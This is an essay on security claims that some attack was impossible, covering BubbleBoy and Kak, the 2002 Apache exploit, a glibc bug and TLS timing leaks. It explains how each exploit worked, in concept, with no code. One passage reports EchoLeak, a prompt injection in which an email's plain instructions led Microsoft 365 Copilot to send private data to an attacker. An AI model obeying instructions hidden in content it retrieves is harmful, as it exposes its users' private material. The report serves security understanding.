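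To be infected by BubbleBoy, an Outlook user had to double-click the message but did not have to open an attachment. In Outlook Express, previewing the message was enough. CBS News' *'Bubbleboy' Virus Infects PCs* gives the impression that the virus could then send itself to others from Outlook Express, but according to Virus Bulletin it needed the full version of Outlook to do so. The virus worked only on computers running Windows 95 or 98 and Internet Explorer 5 without Microsoft's patch.

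A spokesman for Network Associates told CBS News that BubbleBoy broke "one of the long-standing rules", which was that people had to open an attachment to become infected. The company thought the threat serious enough to notify the FBI. But BubbleBoy itself hardly spread. Rothman, in *The Bubbleboy who Cried Wolf*, checked the WildList, a monthly record of viruses that volunteers had found on real computers. BubbleBoy was not on the November list, and then the same three people reported it for several months.

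More than a year after BubbleBoy appeared, Rothman concluded from it that one should never call anything impossible. He also claimed that no later virus had used BubbleBoy's method and that this new class of virus probably had only one member. He argued that the hole was easy to close, that new versions of the software would soon leave few computers vulnerable, and that virus writers would take little pride in exploiting a flaw Microsoft had already announced.

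### Kak

A second member of the class, Kak, was already spreading before the end of 1999. Kak was a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). Symantec's description, reproduced in *Info on the Kak virus*, says it was detected on 27 December 1999. Microsoft's *OLEXP* confirms that it entered through Scriptlet.Typelib, the component that BubbleBoy had used.

Kak differed from BubbleBoy mainly in how it sent itself. According to Kaspersky's *Email-Worm.VBS.KakWorm*, it too began by placing a file in the start-up folder when someone opened or previewed a message. When that file ran, it made the worm the user's default signature in Outlook Express, so every message the user then sent carried a copy. Unlike BubbleBoy, Kak could send itself from Outlook Express, where previewing a message was enough to infect a computer. Its messages were also genuine ones from people the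 recipient knew, so they had no particular subject line that people could be warned about.

IT World Canada's *Sophos ranks the 10 most troubling viruses of 2000* reports that Kak accounted for 17 percent of calls that year to the help desk of Sophos, a British antivirus company. It ranked ahead of the much more famous Love Bug and was among the three most common viruses every month. Help-desk calls are a rough measure because they come from one company's customers, but they are enough to refute Rothman. He was right that users could easily close the hole, but many did not.

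### Which of the hoax's claims came true

The warning contained several claims, and only some of them ever came true.

| Claim in the warning | In 1994 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A virus called "Good Times" is circulating | False | Still false |
| Reading a message can infect a computer | False for ordinary mail programs | True for uncorrected Outlook and Outlook Express |
| Reading it can erase the hard drive | False for ordinary mail programs | Possible, since the flaw let a message delete files |
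| No program has to change hands | False | Still false, since the message contained the program |
| A loop can damage the processor | False | Still false |
| The subject line always identifies the virus | False | Still false, since Kak could arrive under any subject |

Neither BubbleBoy nor Kak erased anyone's hard drive, but a virus writer could have used the same flaw to delete files. The claim about the processor was never true, because an endless loop keeps a processor busy without harming it. Koh wrote that a Commodore PET from the late 1970s was the last machine he knew of that a user's input could physically damage.

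Some experts kept repeating the old denial. Sophos' *Good Times*, a page the company updated in June 2006, still says that "it is impossible for a virus to do what is claimed for Good Times." This is literally true if the virus has to do everything in the warning, including damaging the processor, but a reader would reasonably conclude that opening an email was safe. Yet Sophos had ranked two worms that ran when someone opened or previewed a message as the top viruses of their years, Kak in 2000 and Klez in 2002. Klez made up 24 percent of the viruses customers reported to Sophos in 2002, according to Computerworld's *Sophos*.

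### Scoring the answers

Everyone who called the Good Times warning a hoax was right, but the general principles they gave as reasons scored less well on the test for impossibility claims.

| Statement | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Koh, December 1994: reading email cannot infect a computer | Flat | Refuted by BubbleBoy after almost five years |
| CIAC, December 1994: no known virus infects through reading alone | Careful | Held |
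| CIAC, December 1994: reading a message does not execute it | Flat | Refuted by the metamail flaw after two and a half years |
| CIAC, April 1995: reading with typical mail programs is safe | Limited, but undated | Held for the programs of 1995, failed for those of 1999 |
| PCERT, April 1995: no single virus will work on dozens of systems when displayed | Careful | Held |
| PCERT, April 1995: passing parts of a message to other programs is not a viable way to spread a virus | Hedged | Refuted in substance by Kak after less than five years |
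| McAfee employee, December 1995: no mechanism currently known, apart from particular software | Careful | Held |

Each delay in the table ends at the first clear public demonstration. If Theobald remembered the Apple II correctly, CIAC's unqualified claim was already false when it was published.

PCERT's "effectively nil" was correct only because it described a virus that could do far more than an attacker needed. A virus that worked with one company's operating system and mail programs could reach a huge number of people, because so many used the same ones. PCERT's second exception came closer to the real danger. It said that such an attack would require computers to run other programs automatically when mail arrived, and those programs to permit harmful operations. Outlook Express later met both conditions through its use of Internet Explorer's components.

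Koh and CIAC both stated their assumption that a computer only displays the text of an email. Their mistake was to present this as true of email in general, when it was true only of the software of 1994. Software companies then changed the software for reasons unrelated to viruses. Better mathematics overturned the RSA inventors' estimate, but email attackers needed no great discovery because email software no longer worked as the experts had described.

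BubbleBoy did almost no harm, while Kak was a widespread nuisance. It is unclear whether the old reassurance that reading an email was safe made either worse. The Mercury News story shows that some people dismissed a real warning in 1998 because of the hoax, but nobody counted how many.

### Messages that need no click

Mail programs later stopped running scripts in messages by default, which blocked the method that BubbleBoy and Kak had used. Attackers turned to bugs in the code that decodes pictures and documents, since a phone or computer often processes these before its owner sees them. Security researchers call these attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything.

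In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found one on the iPhone of a Saudi activist. Spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group had arrived through Apple's iMessage in files disguised as animated pictures. Researchers at Google later worked out that the attackers had used a bug in an old image format to combine more than 70,000 simple operations into a small working computer inside the phone's memory. Dullien describes an exploit as a program for a machine that nobody meant to build, and this was an elaborate example.

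In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and documents. The researchers sent an email containing instructions in ordinary sentences, and the attack needed no malformed file or script. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with private material, followed the instructions and sent some of that material to the attacker. The recipient had to use Copilot but did not have to open the email.

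Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak remained a proof of concept. It leaked data without installing anything, so it did not infect a computer in the sense Koh meant. But the attack worked in a plain-text email, the only kind of message for which the 1994 denials had been correct. A language model receives the text it should read and the instructions it should follow in the same form, and Copilot failed to distinguish between them.

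## Software bugs that experts said could not be exploited, 2002 to 2014

Claims that email attacks were impossible took years to be disproved, because someone first had to write riskier mail programs. In June 2002, experts said that a bug in Apache could not be exploited. Apache was the web server (a program that sends pages to visitors) behind over 63 percent of active websites. Two days later, a working attack appeared against the same code the experts had judged, which anyone could read.

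### A length below zero

Browsers sometimes send data, such as a file, to a website. If a browser doesn't know the total size in advance, it can send the data in chunks and announce the length of each one. Apache set aside a fixed space in memory, called a buffer, and compared each announced length with the buffer's size to avoid copying in more than would fit.

The comparison was flawed because it treated the length as a number that could be negative. A 32-bit computer stores a whole number as one of about 4.3 billion patterns of bits, and a program can read half of those patterns either as very large numbers or as negative ones. For example, the same pattern can mean 4,294,967,196 or −100. Apache's comparison read it as −100, which is smaller than any buffer, and accepted the length. Apache then passed the length to a standard routine for copying memory, which read it as the larger number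 and tried to copy over four billion bytes.

An overlong copy is dangerous because it can overwrite an address that the program stores near the buffer. The program runs the instructions at that address when its current task ends, so an attacker who changes the address can make the program run his own instructions. But the program uses the address only after the copy has finished, and a copy of at least two billion bytes should never finish. It should run past the memory that the program is allowed to use, and the operating system should then kill the program. Experts therefore expected only a crash.

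### Five days in June

The security company Internet Security Systems (ISS) announced the bug shortly before noon on Monday 17 June, in ISS X-Force's *Remote Compromise Vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server* (2002). X-Force, the company's research team, had confirmed that attackers could exploit the Windows version of Apache, but believed that "successful exploitation on most Unix platforms is unlikely." Unix is the family of operating systems that includes Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

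The Apache Software Foundation already knew of the bug from another researcher and had to bring its own announcement forward. Cox (2002), in *Apache httpd*, posted it less than an hour and a half after ISS announced the bug. The foundation thought attackers could probably run their own code on 64-bit Unix machines. On 32-bit ones, it wrote, the bug "will cause a segmentation violation and the child will terminate", meaning that the operating system would kill one of Apache's worker processes and Apache would replace it. Apache Software Foundation's *security bulletin 20020617* (2002) repeated the prediction on the foundation's website.

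ISS disagreed that afternoon, replying that the bug was "no more exploitable or unexploitable" on 32-bit machines than on 64-bit ones. It meant that Unix machines of both kinds would only crash. The buffer was held in an area of memory called the stack, and ISS X-Force (2002) argued that a crash was certain unless Apache had over two gigabytes of stack beyond the buffer. It added that anyone who understood the stack would understand "that this is an impossibility."

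On Tuesday, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity posted a test that crashed Apache on a Linux machine. The crash happened inside the copying routine, as the experts had predicted. Apache released corrected versions the same day.

On Wednesday, almost exactly 48 hours after ISS's reply, a group called GOBBLES published a program that took control of Apache on 32-bit OpenBSD machines. GOBBLES wrote in *Remote Apache 1.3.x Exploit* (2002) that it had adapted the program to convince the "experts" that they were wrong. Some people thought the program was a fake, so on Thursday Stefan Esser, a security researcher, explained how it could work. Blue Boar confirmed in *Apache Exploit* (2002) that it worked.

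The Apache Software Foundation also corrected itself on Thursday. Its *security bulletin 20020620* (2002) changed the claim that the bug "will" cause a crash on 32-bit Unix to "should," and said that some such systems "are indeed exploitable due to quirks in their implementation." On Friday night, GOBBLES (2002) released a second version of its exploit in *Ending a few arguments with one simple attachment*, which it said also worked on FreeBSD and NetBSD.

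### Why the copy did not crash

Ben Laurie, who worked on Apache, watched the attack run in a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step. In *Apache Vulnerability through a Proxy?* (Laurie, 2002), he traces the error to the order in which OpenBSD and FreeBSD copied memory. When the source and destination might overlap, their routine copied backwards to avoid overwriting data it had not yet read. It moved four bytes at a time for speed, but first copied up to three left-over bytes. After copying those, it read the length from memory again.

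GOBBLES had arranged for the leftover bytes to overwrite that stored length. The routine therefore started with over four billion bytes to copy, but after it fetched the length again, it had fewer than 66,000. Copying that many overwrote the address the attacker wanted to change without causing a crash.

The experts had tacitly assumed that the length would stay the same throughout the copy. ISS was right that there could not be two gigabytes of stack beyond the buffer, but the attack did not need that much. The mistake was to assume that Apache must crash without it. Aitel's test could not reveal this mistake because it tried only one input on one Linux machine, and Linux used a different copying routine.

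ISS explained in the same reply that the Windows version was easy to attack because Windows kept on the stack the address of the code to run after an error. An overlong copy could change that address too, so the crash would give the attacker control instead of stopping the attack.

Both routes had appeared on a public mailing list six months earlier. 3APA3A (2001), in *memcpy with negative length and destination on heap*, asked whether an attacker could ever exploit a copy with a negative length. A poster called dullien, presumably the Dullien who later wrote about weird machines, suggested the Windows route. 3APA3A replied that if the buffer was on the stack, an attacker might be able to overwrite the length itself.

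### What GOBBLES did not show

GOBBLES also said it could attack Apache on Linux and Solaris. LinuxSecurity's *Threat Becomes Vulnerability Becomes Exploit* repeats the list of systems from the comments in the group's code. But the programs GOBBLES published that week had ready-made settings only for the BSD systems, so people had to take its claim about Linux on trust, as they had the experts' claim about 32-bit Unix. Laurie found that Linux's standard library was not vulnerable in the same way and had "no idea how the Linux attack works." In *Apache Exploit*, dullien (2002) asked how anyone could exploit a negative length on a system that copies forwards.

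One report suggested that someone had attacked Linux. Keel (2002), in *ISS Apache Advisory Response*, described a friend's Linux server that an intruder had entered on 19 April, leaving thousands of log entries about crashed Apache processes. But Dyck (2002), in *A Bad, Bad Situation*, found that failed attacks left the same entries, so the log did not show how the intruder got in. Dyck tried the second GOBBLES program on a fresh copy of OpenBSD and failed, although other users reported success. He also reported that GOBBLES claimed to have had a working attack since November 2001. If so, Apache's prediction was false seven months before it was published.

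Apache's unqualified statement about 32-bit Unix stood for two days. ISS's first statement held up better, because it called exploitation "unlikely" on "most Unix platforms," which allowed for some exceptions, and GOBBLES had publicly demonstrated attacks only on BSD systems. In late June, an expert quoted in Datamation was still discussing what would follow "if Apache was exploitable for Solaris or Linux." Even the 2007 revision of CERT/CC's *Apache web servers fail to handle chunks with a negative size* (2002) mentions only public exploits that "claim" to run an attacker's code, and it doesn't list the systems on which they worked.

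Mituzas (2002), in *Apache worm in the wild*, announced on 28 June that a honeypot had caught a worm that exploited the bug. The worm infected FreeBSD machines but hardly spread. Apache had told all users to upgrade from the start, so its mistake mainly made the upgrade seem less urgent. *Issue 299* (2002) of Apache Week, a newsletter that Cox helped to write, called the effects on 32-bit Unix "minor" and then had to add a correction.

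### One byte too many

The argument in 2014 was about a one-byte error in glibc, the library of basic routines that most Linux programs use. When glibc added ".so" to the name of a certain file, it set aside one byte too few, so it wrote a zero just outside the space reserved for the name. Someone had reported this in 2005 without mentioning security. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, raised it again on 13 July 2014 in *glibc locale issues* (Ormandy, 2014), and soon added that he suspected an attacker could exploit it.

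Florian Weimer of Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, doubted that the bug could be exploited. The zero would land in glibc's records of which memory blocks are in use, and glibc had checks, known as hardening, to detect damage to those records. Weimer (2014), in *glibc locale issues*, asked how likely an attack was, since the hardening "should catch that these days." On 29 July he told other glibc developers that he considered the bug not exploitable, but was unsure because Ormandy disagreed and was usually right. Later that day, Weimer (2014), in *[CVE Request] glibc iconv_open buffer overflow* accepted that the hardening might not help on 32-bit machines and wrote, "I agree with Tavis now."

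Ormandy gave two different accounts of the reaction. On 14 August, Ormandy (2014), in *[CVE Request] glibc iconv_open buffer overflow*, wrote that after he and Weimer had worked on the bug, "everyone is convinced this is exploitable." Eleven days later he published a working attack, and in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit* (2014) he justified this by citing "general skepticism" that had led people to dismiss the bug and lower its severity rating. He did not name the sceptics. This case is a weaker example of a failed impossibility claim than Apache's, because Weimer had admitted he was unsure when he called the bug not exploitable, and he changed his mind four weeks before the attack was published.

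Ormandy's colleague Chris Evans had found the attack very hard to build. The stray zero could make glibc treat a block of memory as free while a program was still using it. Evans (2014) tried to use this against pkexec, a program that ordinary users can start but runs with an administrator's powers. At first he could only crash it, because glibc jumped to an address he could not control. Under the heading "Despair," he considered three other approaches and rejected them all.

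Then he noticed that pkexec also failed to release some of the memory it used. This second bug looked harmless, but it let him fill so much memory with his own data that the uncontrolled jump landed in that data. The hardening properly checked glibc's main list of free blocks but not a second list for large ones, so it did not stop him. The attack gave an ordinary user full control of a computer running the 32-bit version of Fedora 20, a kind of Linux. It failed about one time in eight, but an attacker could run it again.

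Weimer removed the faulty function, `__gconv_translit_find`, the day after Ormandy published the attack. He noted that it had never worked correctly (Weimer, 2014).

Kirch (1998), in *The poisoned NUL byte*, had already shown that one misplaced byte could give an attacker full control of a computer, so experts had less reason to be surprised by Evans's attack in 2014. Two years later, a one-byte error also allowed full control of Google's Chrome OS. *a single byte write opened a root execution exploit* (2016) mentions that the researcher needed 37 pages to explain how.

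### "I cannot see how" and "it cannot be done"

An expert's failure to find an attack is stronger evidence that none exists if he was likely to find one that did. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 bugs are exploitable and that a quick look reveals the attack for 30 percent of those. The expert finds 150 attacks and reports that he cannot see how to exploit the other 850 bugs, but 350 of them, or 41 percent, are exploitable. If he instead searches long enough to find 95 percent of the attacks, he might describe the remaining 525 bugs in the same words, but only 25 of them, or about 5 percent, are exploitable.

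The searches differed widely in length. The dates in ISS's proposed correction show that it had worked on the Apache bug for at least three days, but not how much of that time it spent attacking Unix. GOBBLES searched for two months, according to the comments in its code. If Evans had stopped at "Despair", he could truthfully have reported that a specialist had tried four approaches without success, and many readers would have concluded that the bug was harmless.

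ISS worded its first statement as a belief. Apache's bulletin presented the same kind of reasoning as a fact about what computers "will" do, without describing who had tried what, on which systems or for how long. Cox contributed to both Apache's bulletin and Apache Week's summary, although they looked like two separate opinions.

Evans concluded that the industry should stop "quibbling" about whether a bug is exploitable and spend the time fixing it. He was right in these two cases, since one fix changed a comparison and the other removed a function that did not work. But developers with thousands of bugs and few people have to guess which bugs are dangerous to decide which to fix first. Herley's objection also applies here, because no observation could show that treating every bug as exploitable was excessive.

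### Why many bugs stay unexploited

Apache 2.0 contained the same faulty comparison as the older version. The foundation wrote in both bulletins that attackers could not use it to run code in 2.0, because another check caught the bad length first, and nobody in the dispute produced a counterexample. ISS suspected that this protection was luck. The foundation was as categorical here as it was about 32-bit Unix, but this claim was much easier to support because Apache 2.0 detected the error before any damage was done. The claim about 32-bit Unix required predicting how a program would behave after it had started overwriting its own memory.

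Luck also protected Ubuntu, another kind of Linux, from the attack that Evans built. Because of the length of a folder's name on Ubuntu, the stray zero always fell into an unused gap. On Fedora, the name had an odd number of characters, which left no gap. Evans jokingly called this Ubuntu's "even path prefix length" mitigation and noted that he had not explored every way round it.

Some bugs very similar to Apache's are recorded only as causes of crashes. Launchpad's *CVE 2003-0967* describes one in FreeRADIUS, a program that checks users' passwords, and OSV's *CVE-2005-0108* describes another in an Apache add-on that does a similar job. Both involved copies with a length of −1. 3APA3A (2002), in *Apache Exploit*, thought that attackers could not exploit such bugs in password servers, because the buffer was not on the stack and the copy could not reach its own stored length. That may be why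 nobody recorded anything worse than a crash, but it is also possible that nobody tried very hard to exploit these bugs.

Other bugs go unused because exploiting them takes a lot of work. Ormandy called the glibc bug "fiendishly difficult to exploit", and an attacker first needed an account on the computer. Evans chose the 32-bit version of Fedora to give himself "a break" and invited anyone who managed a 64-bit attack to get in touch. Criminals can usually find something easier, which helps to explain why, by CISA's estimate, they have used only a small share of known vulnerabilities. Manufacturers' exploit ratings and studies of kernel bugs give better evidence of how many of the rest they could have used than two famous disputes do.

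## Timing leaks in encrypted connections called too small to use, 1996 to 2015

In the 2006 and 2008 standards for TLS, the system that encrypts connections to websites, Eric Rescorla and Tim Dierks acknowledged that the time a computer took to reject a message leaked a little information. They thought the leak was too small for anyone to use. In 2013 two researchers measured it and used it to decrypt data.

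### How averaging reveals a small difference

Suppose a server takes 1,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reject a wrong guess at a secret and 1,001 to reject a partly right one. The network adds a random delay that typically varies by 50 microseconds. If an attacker times each guess once, the partly right guess gets the slower reply 50.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

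As with the door lock, averaging many readings shrinks the noise but not the extra microsecond.

| Readings of each guess | Typical error of each average | Chance of picking the partly right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 microseconds | 50.6% |
| 100 | 5 microseconds | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 microseconds | 92% |
| 40,000 | 0.25 microseconds | 99.8% |

The number of readings an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so if delays vary ten times as much, the attacker needs a hundred times as many readings. The same is true if the signal is ten times smaller. Random noise therefore makes a timing attack harder but not impossible in principle, although it may require more readings than any attacker can collect.

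### Kocher's attack and the belief about servers

In December 1995, Kocher told a mailing list that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages (Kocher 1995, *Announce*). The full paper followed in 1996.

To decrypt an RSA message, a computer raises it to a secret power. A simple program goes through the binary digits of that power and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. Some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others, and an attacker who knows the messages can calculate which multiplications should be slow. He guesses that a digit is 1 and subtracts the predicted time of the extra multiplication from each measured decryption time. The remaining times vary less than before if he is right and more if he is wrong. Then he moves on to the next digit.

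In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher tested a timing attack on a 120-megahertz PC. The whole calculation took about 420 milliseconds and typically varied by only a quarter of a millisecond. With 250 measurements, he could tell a right guess at a digit of the secret key from a wrong one about 88 percent of the time. After a wrong guess, none of the later digits fitted, so the attacker could detect the error and go back to correct it.

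Adding random delays was a poor defence. In Kocher's example, an attack that needed 1,000 measurements would need 10 million after the defender added delays varying by a second. He recommended blinding, in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before decrypting it and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the computer is working on, so cannot predict how long the calculation will take.

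Kocher named network-based systems among those potentially at risk. Yet in 2003 Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, described a general belief that timing attacks could not work on web servers because other programs running there would mask the decryption times. They quoted nobody, so there is no dated statement to assess. But the encryption libraries of the time suggest that the belief was real. Libgcrypt and Cryptlib had no defence against timing attacks, and OpenSSL, the most widely used library, offered a defence called blinding but left it off by default.

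People also believed, with better reason, that common versions of RSA were immune. To save time, OpenSSL calculated separately with the two secret primes behind each key. Kocher's original method fails against this approach because an attacker who doesn't know the primes cannot predict how long the calculations will take.

### Timing a web server from half a mile away

Brumley and Boneh used that shortcut to find one of the primes. OpenSSL's decryption time changes abruptly when the number it decrypts passes the prime. The program does an extra subtraction more often for numbers just below the prime, and switches to a slower way of multiplying for numbers just above it. These two effects work against each other, so the attacker looks for a large difference in either direction.

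The attacker finds the prime one binary digit at a time. For each digit, he sends the server two numbers, one with that digit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, each disguised as part of the normal opening of a secure connection. The server decrypts each number, finds the result invalid and returns an error, and the attacker times the reply. If the two reply times differ by a large amount, the prime lies between the two numbers and the digit is 0, and if they differ by a small amount, the digit is 1.

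Timing one pair of numbers gave too weak a signal, so Brumley and Boneh replaced each number with 400 neighbouring ones and timed each of those seven times, for a total of 5,600 queries per bit. They needed only the first 256 bits, half of the prime, because they could recover the rest using a known mathematical method. The attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours for a 1,024-bit key. It worked against an Apache server half a mile away across the Stanford campus, with three routers in between. A total difference of about one millisecond over the 400 numbers was enough, or about 2.5 microseconds per decryption.

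Brumley and Boneh ran their attack on a university network, not the open internet, and a server's owner might notice 1.4 million failed connections. The results also depended on small details of the software. When they added six do-nothing instructions to their test program, the time difference for one digit reversed. They warned developers not to conclude that a program was safe because a test attack had failed, since the next small change could expose it.

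On 14 March, Wysopal (2003) shared the result with a security mailing list in *OpenSSL Private Key Disclosure*. OpenSSL then turned blinding on by default, which stopped the attack but reduced speed by 2 to 10 percent. In 2005, Acıiçmez, Schindler and Koç made the attack on unprotected servers more than ten times as efficient.

### The sentence in the TLS standards

The leak in TLS came from a different step, the check for tampering. In CBC mode, then the most common, TLS encrypts data in blocks, usually of 16 bytes. The sender first calculates a tag, typically 20 bytes long, from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can detect any change. The sender then adds padding to fill the last block and encrypts everything. One byte of padding must be 00, two bytes 01 01, three bytes 02 02 02, and so on.

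The tag does not cover the padding, so an attacker can tamper with the padding separately. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that anyone who can learn whether altered padding still looks valid can use this information to decrypt the message. A year later, Brice Canvel and colleagues got this information from OpenSSL by timing its replies, which came sooner when the padding was bad because OpenSSL then skipped the tag check.

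In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2*, Rescorla and Dierks (2008) kept the remedy from version 1.1 of checking the tag every time. But when the padding is invalid, the receiver cannot tell where the message ends, so they suggested assuming that there is no padding and checking everything. They noted that this left a small timing channel, because a longer message can take longer to check, but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable."

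They gave two reasons. First, the functions used to calculate tags process a message in large, 64-byte blocks, so a few extra bytes usually fit into the last block and take no extra time. Second, the signal was small. One more block takes 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, well under a microsecond on a modern machine, and network delays usually vary by more than that.

The blocks are large and the timing signal is small, as the standards said, but neither fact rules out an attack. An attacker can choose the length of a message so that one byte determines whether the server has to process another block. He can also average many readings to detect a small signal. Brumley and Boneh had shown this against a web server three years before the first of the two standards, with a signal only about five to nine times larger. The number of readings needed grows with the square of the reduction in signal,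 so the TLS signal would need some 25 to 80 times as many in similar conditions. The designers had good reason to expect that an attack would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible.

Rescorla had also co-written the 2003 guidelines advising protocol designers to assume that an attacker controls the connection. Such an attacker can alter messages and time every reply the victim sends.

### Lucky Thirteen

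*Lucky Thirteen* (2013), by AlFardan and Paterson of Royal Holloway, describes an attack using messages that decrypt to exactly 64 bytes and end with the block the attacker wants to read. If the attacker flips bits in the preceding encrypted block, the same bits flip in the decrypted last block, even though he cannot see it. The server then tries to read the end of that block as padding, removes the tag, adds 13 bytes of header and checks the result.

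| End of the last block | Padding removed | Bytes checked | Hashing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 01 | 2 bytes | 55 | 4 |
| 00 | 1 byte | 56 | 5 |
| Invalid padding | None | 57 | 5 |

The server can check at most 55 bytes in four steps, so it replies slightly sooner when the block ends in 01 01 (or, much more rarely, in longer valid padding). The attacker tries up to 65,536 changes to the last two bytes, finds the one that gives the fastest replies, and works out the original bytes. Each of the other 14 bytes takes at most 256 changes. The attack is called Lucky Thirteen because the 13 bytes of header bring the total to 55 when the padding is 01 01, though AlFardan and Paterson pointed out that a 12-byte header would have suited the attack even better.

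In AlFardan and Paterson's laboratory, the attacker and the server were on the same local network. Timing each change 128 times takes about 8.4 million messages. TLS closes the connection after every bad message, so the victim has to open a new connection for each one and send the same secret in the same place each time. AlFardan and Paterson estimated this would take about 64 hours, but did not carry out the full attack on TLS.

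They did recover one byte of a TLS message when they already knew the byte next to it. This succeeded every time with 65,536 connections and 93 percent of the time with half as many. They also attacked DTLS, a version of TLS that can keep a connection open after an error, which lets an attacker send several bad messages in a row and add up their delays. They called this attack fully practical.

They also described versions for TLS that needed fewer connections. A malicious web page could make the victim's browser open the connections, each carrying the cookie that keeps the user logged in to a site. They estimated that this would take about 8,200 connections per byte of the cookie. They thanked Rescorla for pointing out that this kind of trick would strengthen the attack. But they expected the attack to fail, or to need far more connections, if the attacker was more than a couple of network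 hops away.

Others had already noticed the leak. In September 2012 Alfredo Pironti, Pierre-Yves Strub and Karthikeyan Bhargavan described essentially the same one but, as AlFardan and Paterson report, dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network." In a comment in the TLS code of the programming language Go, Adam Langley had described how to align a message to exploit the leak. He ended the comment by noting that Go leaked no more than OpenSSL did, and quoted it in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013).

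Paterson had helped to prove in 2011 that this part of TLS was secure, provided that an attacker could not tell why a message had failed to decrypt. The proof was still correct, but his new attack showed that real software did not meet this condition.

Someone could probably have built the attack in 2006. Brumley and Boneh had used a computer's precise built-in counter in 2003, and AlFardan and Paterson found that medians and other percentiles were enough for the statistics. Green (2013) was therefore too generous in *Attack of the week* when he wrote that the designers had been "basically correct" for several years, until computers had such counters and researchers had better statistics.

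### The repair

Random delays would not have helped much, because an attacker can average them out. OpenSSL instead adopted about 500 lines of new code by Langley that made every check take the same time. AlFardan and Paterson tested an early version and still found a timing difference. Langley measured it at 16 cycles out of about 18,000 and traced it to a single division, which the processor finished sooner for smaller numbers.

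That signal was 30 to 60 times smaller than the original, so an attack would have needed roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many connections. Langley thought it was probably too small to exploit but removed it anyway, because people had already "solved" this problem twice. He also warned that an attacker might one day run programs on the same machine as the server, where the processor's cache allows much finer timing.

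### Amazon's two defences

In June 2015 Amazon released s2n, a TLS library of about 6,000 lines, compared with 70,000 for the equivalent part of OpenSSL. Amazon wanted code that people could easily check, and three outside teams had evaluated it. To defend against Lucky Thirteen, s2n did extra work to even out the time the tag check took, and it waited a random time of up to ten seconds after any error.

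Albrecht and Paterson, in *Lucky Microseconds* (2015), got around both defences. The first defence added bytes so that the tag calculation always received the same number. But the calculation processes new bytes only once it has collected 64, and for a message of the right length the added bytes brought the total only to 60, so the extra work never happened and a timing difference of about 500 cycles remained.

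The second defence, a random delay spread evenly over ten seconds, was weaker than it looked because s2n chose its delays in whole microseconds. Such a delay typically varies by 2.9 seconds, which is 2.9 million times a one-microsecond signal. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of that ratio, 8.3 trillion, so an attacker should have needed trillions of times as many. But whole-microsecond delays don't change fractions of a microsecond. If one kind of message takes 400.20 microseconds to reject and another takes 400.35, adding 7,310,522 microseconds to the first and 83,914 to the second leaves the .20 and .35 intact, so the attacker can ignore the whole microseconds and compare the fractions.

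Real computers do not resume exactly on time after a delay, which blurred the fractions, but not evenly enough to hide the signal. Albrecht and Paterson estimated that about 28,000 connections would be enough to distinguish two kinds of message. They called this estimate optimistic because it came from an artificial test without network noise. They also tested the real s2n, with its maximum delay shortened to a hundredth of a second, and found the same pattern. They did not recover a whole message.

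Amazon fixed both problems in July 2015, within two weeks of the first report. Manuel Barbosa and colleagues later found that one of the fixes allowed for 8 bytes where the calculation needed 9, although everyone who had reviewed the change knew this kind of calculation very well.

In its reply, *s2n and Lucky 13*, Amazon conceded that the delays had made an attack tens of millions of times harder, not trillions, but found it "difficult to conceive of circumstances where it is exploitable" against TLS in the real world. It argued that Wi-Fi and long-distance connections vary too much for such precise timing, that browsers usually give up after three failed attempts, and that a company monitoring its servers would notice millions of errors. Fewer than 10 percent of connections to Amazon's cloud still used CBC mode, and nobody had used the affected versions of s2n in production. Amazon estimated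 that recovering an eight-character password would take about 20 years.

These arguments are good, but some of the numbers are shaky. AWS treated the 64 hours in the original research as the time needed to recover one byte, but it was the time for two, and the other 14 bytes in the block then take much less time. AWS also admitted that it had known about the weakness in its first defence, but had attacked its own software and failed to measure any difference. Twelve years earlier, Brumley and Boneh had warned against relying on that kind of test.

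Amazon did not copy OpenSSL's repair because it would have made s2n almost 10 percent longer and harder to check. Ordinary coding mistakes can expose a server's memory or let an attacker run programs on it, which is much worse than a leak that takes millions of attempts to use.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.1 and 1.2, 2006 and 2008: the timing channel is not believed to be exploitable | Refuted in February 2013, after about seven years and four and a half years |
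| Pironti, Strub and Bhargavan, September 2012: the difference is too small to measure over a network | Refuted on a local network within five months |
| AlFardan and Paterson, 2013: the attack in its current form is no significant danger to ordinary users | Held, as far as anyone knows |
| AWS, 2015: real-world use against TLS is hard to conceive of | Not refuted |

The claim in the standards is unusually easy to judge because it has a date, qualified authors and stated reasons. It was hedged, but programmers followed the accompanying advice, and OpenSSL and several other libraries leaked timing information as a result. Recovering a single byte was enough to refute it, since the claim was that no one could exploit the channel at all. Rescorla and Dierks had also acknowledged the leak, which showed researchers exactly where to look.

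The claim that the attack would do little practical harm has held up better, since nobody appears to have reported a real victim. In a Q&A about their work, AlFardan and Paterson wrote that only a determined attacker close to the victim's machine could carry it out, but added that attacks only get better with time. Green judged it "borderline practical" for DTLS and more theoretical for TLS.

However, that record mostly covers the period after the leak had been fixed. OpenSSL released its fix the day after the attack became public, and most other major libraries followed within weeks. Paterson reported in *TLS Security* that Microsoft considered its earlier changes sufficient. Attackers therefore had little time to improve the method while most servers were still vulnerable, and nobody can say what they would have achieved if the developers had trusted the reassurance and not fixed the leak.

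## Speculative execution and shared processor caches, 1995 to 2026

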